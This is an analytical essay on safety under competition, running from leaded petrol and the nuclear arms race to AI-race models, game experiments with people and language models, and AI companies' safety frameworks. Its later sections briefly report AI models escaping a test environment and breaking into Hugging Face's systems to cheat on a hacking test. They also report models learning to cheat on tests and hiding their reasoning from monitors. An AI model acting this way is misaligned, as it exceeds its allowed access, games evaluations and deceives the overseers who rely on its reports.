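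Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous when five workers died in 1924 after exposure to tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The companies selling the additive suspended sales the next year, but a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. The committee asked for further research, and scientists paid by the industry did most of it for the next four decades.

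A refiner would have had to spend more to make petrol of the same grade without lead. The lead settled in streets and homes, where it damaged children's brains. As with the mines at Picher, this harm did not reduce the sellers' profits, and it continued for decades.

Leaded petrol began to decline partly because American carmakers fitted catalytic converters in the 1970s to meet new limits on smog. Lead ruins these devices, so the government required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. As refiners used less lead, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980. This gave regulators strong evidence that petrol had been a major source of that lead.

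Most rich countries had stopped selling leaded petrol for cars by about 2000. A United Nations campaign then helped more than 100 other countries do the same. Algeria was the last to stop, in 2021. In 2010 the chemical company Innospec pleaded guilty to bribing officials to keep selling the lead additive in Indonesia and Iraq. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

Governments could remove lead from gasoline one country at a time because most of the lead harms people near the roads where cars burn it. Each country therefore had a reason to act alone, as the United States had when it joined the Montreal Protocol. Even so, almost a century passed between the first and last sales of leaded gasoline for cars.

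### The nuclear arms race

The United States and Britain entered the race for the atomic bomb because they mistakenly feared that Germany would build one first. Germany had given up on making a bomb in time for the war, and Allied investigators found strong evidence of this in late 1944. The American project continued, though one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left it when he learned that there was no German bomb.

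Being first to build nuclear weapons gave the United States a monopoly for only four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The American stockpile then grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 31,000 in 1967. Fear of falling behind drove much of this growth. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a few long-range missiles. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, said in 1967 that his country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

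Domestic interests also drove the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The American army, navy and air force competed for missiles of their own, and weapons makers and politicians wanted the contracts. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter challenged the idea that exaggerated fears drove the race. He showed that American officials in the 1960s had often underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build.

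The nuclear arms race made both sides accept serious dangers. The United States kept bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium, and the air force ended the flights after the Greenland crash. Nuclear tests in the open air also spread fallout over countries that had no part in the race. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test only underground.

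Early limits on weapons often shifted competition to whatever the limits didn't cover. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. Later treaties required reductions. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and allowed inspectors to check. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 by 2025.

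Treaties were only partly responsible for this decline. Much of it followed the end of the Cold War, when both governments wanted to save money and had less to fear from each other. In 1991 they withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. But treaties made the cuts easier to verify, and verification reduces the kind of uncertainty that McNamara described.

By 2026 most of this system had gone. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections under it stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement, leaving the two largest arsenals with no binding limit. China, which had never accepted such a limit, had about 600 warheads in 2025 and was adding them faster than any other country. Arsenals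 are still far smaller than in 1986, but governments now have less information about one another's forces and fewer agreed limits on them.

### Drawing a rule from chosen cases

Economists write about QWERTY and light-water reactors because they look like mistakes, so these examples cannot show how often inferior technologies lock in. Among 2,000 technical standards, for example, an author could find 20 inferior ones whether inferior standards locked in 1% of the time or 50%. One sound example would refute the claim that markets always choose the best technology, but even that is hard to establish because nobody can observe how the losing technology would have developed.

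Golder and Tellis avoided part of this problem by choosing product categories and then tracing the pioneers in each, whether or not they survived. They still studied only products that eventually found a market, so they may have underestimated how often pioneers fail. Hill and Stein had a nearly complete record of one field, including its less exciting discoveries. Their finding should apply best to races in which contestants can save time by skipping checks and lose something by finishing second. Careless work may do much more harm in a race where nobody can redo it.

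The nuclear arms race is a single case in which many causes acted together, so it cannot show how often rival states reach agreement in time. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that is weak evidence that the race was safe, because people can study the record only if they survived. The archives are better evidence of why governments built so many weapons than of how close they came to using them.

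## Models and experiments on AI races

Researchers who expect a race to build advanced AI, similar to the nuclear arms race, have written models in which they can change one factor at a time, such as the number of rivals or how much each knows about the others. Nobody can rerun the nuclear arms race to test such changes. More recently, they have turned one of these models into a game and watched people and AI systems play it.

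### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) sets out the model that a lot of later work starts from. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

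A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so a larger µ makes skill count for more compared with haste. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a large gain if µ is 0.5 and a small one if µ is 10.

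Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it also causes more disasters in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

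*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams are completely safe. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). When µ = 2 and the teams are fully hostile to each other (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is zero with two teams and 60% with five.

If each team knows its own capability *x*, it chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

A weak team now knows that it will seldom win. Extra risk therefore rarely costs it anything, while a better chance of winning is still worth having, so it cuts corners. Stronger teams then have to cut some too. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin Δ over the next team matters, and the leader chooses

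*s* = Δ/*e*

The leader hurries just enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by trying to catch up. A leader who is 0.2 ahead of a bitter enemy accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster. When teams know only their own capabilities, and µ is no more than *en* − *e* + 1, it is

1 − *n*µ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)]

When they know everyone's, and µ is at least *e*, it is

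1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/[*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*]

The table applies these formulas, and the matching one for larger µ, to four races.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

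The risk of disaster is lowest in every row when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. When teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own, the risk is usually higher than when they know only their own, but it is lower when enmity is low and haste matters a lot, as in the last row. Adding teams also usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters most. In that case, with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak.

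The nuclear arms race seems to contradict the model's result that teams are safer when they know less about their rivals, since American fears of a missile gap that did not exist made the race worse. But the uninformed teams in the model know the true range of capabilities and assume nothing else about their rivals, so they never exaggerate the threat. Real governments can overestimate how close a rival is, which makes the result a poor argument for secrecy in a real race. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes trust harder to build, and they prefer to lower enmity through shared projects and mergers.

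### How far away the prize is

The race in that model ends in a single step, while the one in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) lasts many rounds. Racers earn a little each round from their existing products, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A racer who skips safety work moves *v* times as fast but has a probability *r* of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Racers copy whichever behaviour earns more.

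When the finish is close, the prize is so much larger than the earnings along the way that those earnings can be ignored. If two safe racers split the prize and earn an average of 1 each per round, two unsafe racers split the same prize in less time and earn an average of *v*(1 − *r*) each. An unsafe racer facing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 2*v*(1 − *r*), while the safe one earns nothing. If unsafe racers are 1.5 times as fast, the earnings are as follows.

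| Risk of a setback | Two safe racers, each | Two unsafe racers, each | Unsafe racer against a safe one | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Safe |

Racers as a group do better if they act safely when *r* is above 1 − 1/*v*, which is 33% here. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, regulation helps, because all the racers would gain from a rule that none of them would follow alone. Above 78%, they act safely without regulation, and below 33%, regulation makes them worse off. With more than two racers, the range in which they need regulation grows until no level of risk is high enough to make them act safely without it.

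A distant finish changes the result because the prize is worth less per round. Han and colleagues consider a prize of 10,000 in a market worth 4 a round, where safety work costs 1 a round. The prize is worth 100 a round in a race of 100 rounds but only 0.01 a round in a race of a million, so racers in the longer race care mainly about what they earn each round. Suppose that in the longer race the risk of a setback is again 60%, and customers or regulators have a 10% chance per round of catching unsafe work, which then earns nothing that round. An unsafe racer facing a safe one earns 0.86 a round, less than the 1 it would earn by being safe, so safe behaviour spreads.

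Retaliation is also more useful in a longer race. A racer who starts out safe and then copies its rival loses only one round's advantage to a rival that plays unsafe. That loss hardly matters over a million rounds, but in a short race it can decide who wins the prize.

The same competitors, facing the same risk, may have reason to rush or to be careful depending on how soon they expect the race to end. A company that expects a decisive breakthrough next year has less reason to be careful than one that expects steady sales for decades.

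Han and colleagues also conclude that when the finish is far off and setbacks are rare, governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking. This follows from measuring social welfare as the racers' average earnings. They also tested the case where a setback hurts the other racers, and the results for a close finish stayed the same. But they give no weight to people outside the race, and a government that counted them would want caution at lower levels of risk.

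### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot stay out of the race, so the model cannot show whether the race is worth running. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses that question with a model of firms trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or outdo people at most mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which helps it reach AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe.

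As more firms share the industry's resources, each puts a larger part of its own into speed. Past a certain number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, but they all keep racing. Dziuda, who teaches at the policy school UChicago Harris, explains in an article from the school (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

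Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, that every firm loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120, while a firm that leaves the race to others can expect −200. If entering gives a firm an even chance of winning and doesn't change the danger, it expects −160, so it enters. Every firm would prefer that nobody raced, because each would then get 0. But a firm's expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether or not it enters, so making the catastrophe worse would not persuade any single firm to stop.

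In this model, limiting the computing power that developers can obtain, as many proposals for slowing a race would do, could backfire in an industry with only a few developers. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, they put some of the extra resources into safety and the danger falls, but above a critical number of firms, extra resources increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can help, as can a cautious public project whose presence leads private firms to slow down. The critical number for real companies must depend on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and nobody has a reliable figure for either.

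In the model, firms also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, the others should slow down too, and all may be better off. According to UChicago Harris, a company that calls for rules while spending billions on speed may therefore be sincere about both.

### A race with human players

All of these models assume that racers work out or gradually learn which strategies benefit them most. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a version of Han's model into a game to test how people behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Each person ran an imaginary company in a race against one other player.

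In each round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, giving an expected length of nine rounds. The player who had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the points.

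A winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk, however unsafe they had been.

If players make the same choice in all nine rounds, two safe players tie and earn 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each. A safe player facing an unsafe one loses the race and keeps 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. An unsafe player who escapes a setback earns 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 for beating a safe player, or 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 for tying with another unsafe one. Multiplying these two payoffs by the chance of escaping gives the expected payoffs for unsafe players.

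| Maximum risk | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, unsafe play earns more than safe play whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 90%, a player whose rival is safe earns 59 by playing safe and only about 12 by playing unsafe, so mutual safety is stable. But a player whose rival is unsafe earns 6.8 by playing unsafe and 5.4 by playing safe, so mutual unsafety is also stable, even though both players would earn almost nine times as much if both played safe. Both outcomes are stable at any maximum risk between about 51% and 92%.

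Safety requires much less trust in the rival at 90% than at 60%. At 60%, safety is the better choice only if the rival is at least 68% likely to be safe too, while at 90%, a 3% chance is enough. Based on these figures, one would expect far more caution in the 90% group.

A race to the bottom, in which each player gains by being unsafe but both end up worse off, occurs only when the maximum risk is between about 13% and 51%. None of the experiment's three groups had a maximum risk in that range, so, at least for players who never change their behaviour, the experiment did not test this kind of race.

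Because players can also react to each other, always playing safe is a poor strategy. A player who is unsafe once and then copies an always-safe rival finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, this player's risk of a setback after nine rounds is only 10%, and the expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han found that the stable strategy at 90% risk is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player using this strategy is unsafe in eight rounds out of nine, loses by half a step and keeps 16.6 points. The player faces no risk because only winners suffer setbacks in the game. A real company that cut corners and came second could still cause an accident.

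### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two hypotheses. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how they played. The results supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players were unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not usefully predict how they raced.

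The researchers added the 10% group later, after it became clear that people were not playing as the original model predicted. Its members played unsafely 64% of the time. The difference is significant in a simple comparison, but not in the fuller analysis, which adjusts for players' backgrounds and for the influence of paired players on each other. Besides facing different risks, the groups played on different dates, and 69% of players in the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

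Both predictions failed, so the researchers looked for other patterns. The strongest was that the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had made an unsafe choice in the previous round than if the rival had made a safe one. Players who opened with an unsafe choice also tended to be less safe later.

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker, though it comes first in the paper's title. In one version of the analysis, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, provided both players had just been safe. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and it was not significant in a version that left out players' opening moves. After a player's own unsafe choice, the trend was in the opposite direction. The effect of position is hard to isolate because unsafe players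 move faster, so many of those in front are ahead because they were already taking risks.

Nobody predicted these patterns in advance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. A larger problem is that every player had a rival and a prize to win. Without a comparison group that faced the same risks and rewards alone, the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less safe. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that people also copy each other's last move in repeated games without a race. Their result fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, but caution should spread in the same way.

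They also built an evolutionary model of the game. When its players strongly prefer to copy whoever earns more, almost all of them play unsafely at a maximum risk of 60% and almost none do at 90%, which is very different from how people played. Earnings matter much less in the version that fits best. A player in that version who meets someone earning 50 points more copies them 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the choice were random. A model with that much noise can match the overall level of unsafe play without explaining much about why people chose it.

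### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports on the same game played by language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. It compares seven models, each playing against a copy of itself, with the human players. The table gives the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds, across all three levels of risk.

| Players | Unsafe choices |
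|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

Claude Opus 5 followed the payoffs worked out above most closely. It was unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and hardly ever when the risk was high, so its two copies could collect 59 points each in the riskier games. However, copies of one model tend to choose alike, which makes mutual safety easier to reach than it would be between rival companies' systems. The Gemini models also became safer as the risk rose, but they were still unsafe 54% to 70% of the time when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano was nearly always safe, even at 10%, where safety loses points.

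GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as the human players but chose its moves differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, but it was of little use in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. People also varied much more. Pham and colleagues sorted all the games into eleven common patterns of play and found human examples of every one, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

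A model can produce a plausible series of moves without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues also tested comprehension. They put 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always looked up the payoff for a single round correctly. But it worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, updated it correctly after a move 22% of the time, and got the expected payoff right 17% of the time.

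The model's choices were also unstable. When the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic for each round, its unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, though the margins of error overlap. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the same game in different stories. The story affected the model's choices only when P meant safe, and the model answered most questions about the state of the game incorrectly in that test.

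These checks are a good reason not to assume that every sequence of moves reflects a strategy. They don't show whether the seven models in the main comparison understood the race, because nobody asked those models the questions used in the checks. A small model's failures are weak evidence about a much more capable model such as Claude Opus 5.

Instructions had a very large effect on how the models played. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest executive than with the most cautious, depending on the model. The difference was 98 points for GPT-5.4-nano, but raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90% changed its play by about one point. A company that used such a model to make decisions would choose its attitude to risk when it wrote the instructions.

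The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two GPT models. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players grew, although in theory more rivals should mean more danger. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe between 84% and 87% of the time. The payoffs changed along with the number of players, so this is not a clean test of the theory.

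In those larger races, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), as a fear of falling behind would produce. With a bold executive, the pattern reversed (50% when last and 63% when leading), probably because the players who took the most risks had moved into the lead.

### Who pays for an accident

In both experiments, a setback wipes out the winner's points and harms nobody else. Han and colleagues' main model works the same way, while Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster is equally bad for every team in the race. An accident with advanced AI might mostly harm people outside the race, as lead from petrol did, but none of the human or machine players had to consider that kind of harm.

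Suppose that an always-unsafe winner still has a 60% chance of an accident but bears only a sixth of the loss on average, and the public bears the rest. The winner's expected payoffs are then those in the 10% row of the payoff table, where being unsafe gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does. To keep mutual safety stable, the winner would have to bear at least 86% of the loss.

In the 10% game too, unsafe play could do more harm than good once outsiders are counted. Two unsafe players together earn 4.4 points more than two safe players would, and they have 0.2 setbacks between them on average. If each setback harmed the public by more than 22 points, about a fifth of the prize, the total harm would outweigh the players' gain. However large that harm became, the players' own incentives would stay the same.

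Making companies pay for the damage they cause would bring their incentives closer to those in the lower rows of the table. But no company can pay more than it owns, so even strict liability would leave the public with most of the loss from the worst accidents.

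## How AI developers and governments have acted under competition

The leading AI developers publish rules for handling dangerous models, and some of these rules depend on how careful their rivals are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their rules since the start of 2025. Researchers can check models of competitive races against these revisions, release dates, staff accounts and government statements. But a company may also hurry because customers want a product or its managers think the danger is small. Competition explains a decision only if the company would probably have chosen differently without rivals.

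### Clauses about careless rivals

Each company's safety framework defines capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and describes the precautions the company will take once a model reaches them.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, effective 14 May 2025, required the company to pause training if a new model needed stronger security than the company had in place. A footnote allowed an exception if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent precautions and put the world at serious risk. In that case, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then also acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government.

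OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (updated 15 April 2025) has a similar clause headed "Marginal risk". If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI listed this approach among the changes from the previous version. According to Fortune (2025), critics of the updated framework focused on this clause.

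In February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The overview of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, does not repeat that warning, but the company still writes that some precautions protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When it decides whether to release a model that people could misuse, it may also consider its rivals' models. If those are similarly capable and have few precautions, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Unlike OpenAI's clause, this one does not require the company to stay safer than the rival.

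Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if the company has a clear lead. That promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If rivals are close behind and careless, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model similarly takes more care the further ahead it is.

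| Framework | What the company may do if rivals are careless | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its safeguards | Must announce it and stay safer than the rival |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Lower its required safeguards | Must acknowledge the risk and argue for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Count the risk its own release adds as probably low | Remaining risk must be acceptable |
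| Anthropic, July 2026 | Proceed without meeting its industry-wide recommendations | Promises to delay if it has a clear lead |

### When a rival's carelessness is a good excuse

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both consider marginal risk, the risk that one more release adds to what already exists. If there is a 5% chance that terrorists will use a rival's unguarded model to cause a disaster, releasing a second unguarded model of equal ability adds little risk, because the terrorists can already use the first. But the risk of a model escaping its developer's control grows with each careless developer. If each one independently has a 5% chance of causing a disaster this way, two create a 9.75% chance, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first.

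A rival's carelessness is therefore a much better reason to relax precautions against misuse than to relax precautions against loss of control. Google DeepMind's framework partly follows this distinction. The company considers rivals' deployment precautions when it assesses misuse risk, but the matching clause on models that can do AI research does not mention them. OpenAI's clause covers every kind of capability the company tracks, including AI that improves itself. The clause's condition about overall risk should rule out most adjustments for self-improving AI if OpenAI applies it strictly.

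OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the careless rival also limits how far precautions can fall. Suppose one company drops to 6 on a 10-point scale of precautions. Others following OpenAI's rule could drop to 7, but they couldn't cite a more careful company as a reason to go lower. The least careful company would still determine how far the others could drop.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

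Anthropic's rewrite is the clearest case of a company changing a safety rule because of competition, since Anthropic gave that reason. It described a "collective action problem" in which a developer that paused alone would let those with the weakest protections set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

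Yet Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule because of what it expected its rivals to do. It may be right about them, but if every company acts on the same expectation, companies can weaken their precautions before any of them has been careless.

Anthropic also had reasons to rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy that did not depend on rivals. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. According to thezvi's critical review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake, which would be a reason to change the policy even without competitors. The old thresholds were also becoming harder to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its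 models could replace an entry-level researcher.

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic had always been free to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy if other developers did not make similar commitments, though he accepts that the company gave a different impression. A reader commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had never described the commitments as depending on rivals. Version 2.2 of the policy partly supports both, because Anthropic put the promise to pause in the main text and the exception in a footnote.

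The new policy also commits Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and to have outsiders review some of them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy research group GovAI judges it better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

To show that Anthropic has taken more risk, someone would have to identify a model it trained after February 2026 that its old policy would have stopped, because a weaker written promise is not enough evidence by itself.

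### Release dates and testing time

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-5.1 followed 97 days later, and GPT-5.2 came 29 days after that. Between those last two releases, Google released Gemini 3, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI would probably have felt less urgency without Gemini 3. But the shorter gap does not show that the company skipped safety work, and the later releases were smaller updates.

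Technical progress also shortens the time between releases. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training. A company without rivals could have made the same improvements but would have had less reason to release each one immediately.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cites reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which it spent about six months making safer before releasing it in 2023. Competition may have caused this, but OpenAI was also moving to automated tests that it could run on every new model, with deeper checks from time to time. Better tools may let testers do the same work in fewer days, so the shorter reviews could be more thorough than their length suggests.

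Anthropic's records describe a case in which the company's own safety policy, rather than competition, led to rushed testing. The first version of the policy required tests every three months. Anthropic found that this schedule led teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and on one occasion they finished three days late to improve the quality of the work. The company extended the interval to six months in October 2024.

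### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, including an unreleased one, had escaped a test environment. They had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on a hacking test. Soon afterwards, OpenAI was evaluating another unreleased model, Astra, and announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development because its framework required it to, and that it told the White House voluntarily.

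On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run of this training on hold while it studied smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

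The pause is good evidence that a written rule can slow a company in a close race. OpenAI had set the threshold before it knew which model would reach it, and stopping gave rivals time to catch up. But under its framework, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company at first said only that it would slow down. It is unclear whether slowing down complied with the rule, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes only preliminary evidence that Astra might qualify.

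OpenAI had other reasons to pause. A model that breaks into another company's systems creates legal trouble and alarms customers, and US lawmakers were already working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A company without rivals would have had the same reasons, and it could have paused longer without falling behind. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner welcomed the pause. In her view, pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, so no fixed delay is right for every model. GPT-6.2 Astra was publicly available by November 2026, but OpenAI had not set a clear release date for it before the pause, so outsiders cannot tell how long the pause delayed it.

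### What staff and executives have said

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their two main concerns, which are that models trained with rewards for passing tests learn to cheat on them, and that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

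Some employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Employees can see decisions that outsiders cannot, so their fears deserve attention. But these sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. The published summaries include no example of a release that executives approved over safety objections, which would be stronger evidence than a fear about future decisions.

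The desire for profit is also different from pressure from rivals, since shareholders may push a company to sell more even if it has no competitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their original sale price on the day of the Axios report. Staff and executives may also disagree about the size of the danger.

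OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. The delay is better evidence of restraint than a statement because Anthropic gave up training time.

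Executives at both companies have also asked for a slower race. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though he did not want to stop training. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits" and said progress beyond them should depend on how well developers understand their models. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) quotes both essays. A developer with no rivals could slow down without asking anyone else to, so these appeals suggest that the companies feel pressure from one another. The appeals do not show how much each company would slow down if the others agreed.

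### Models kept inside the company

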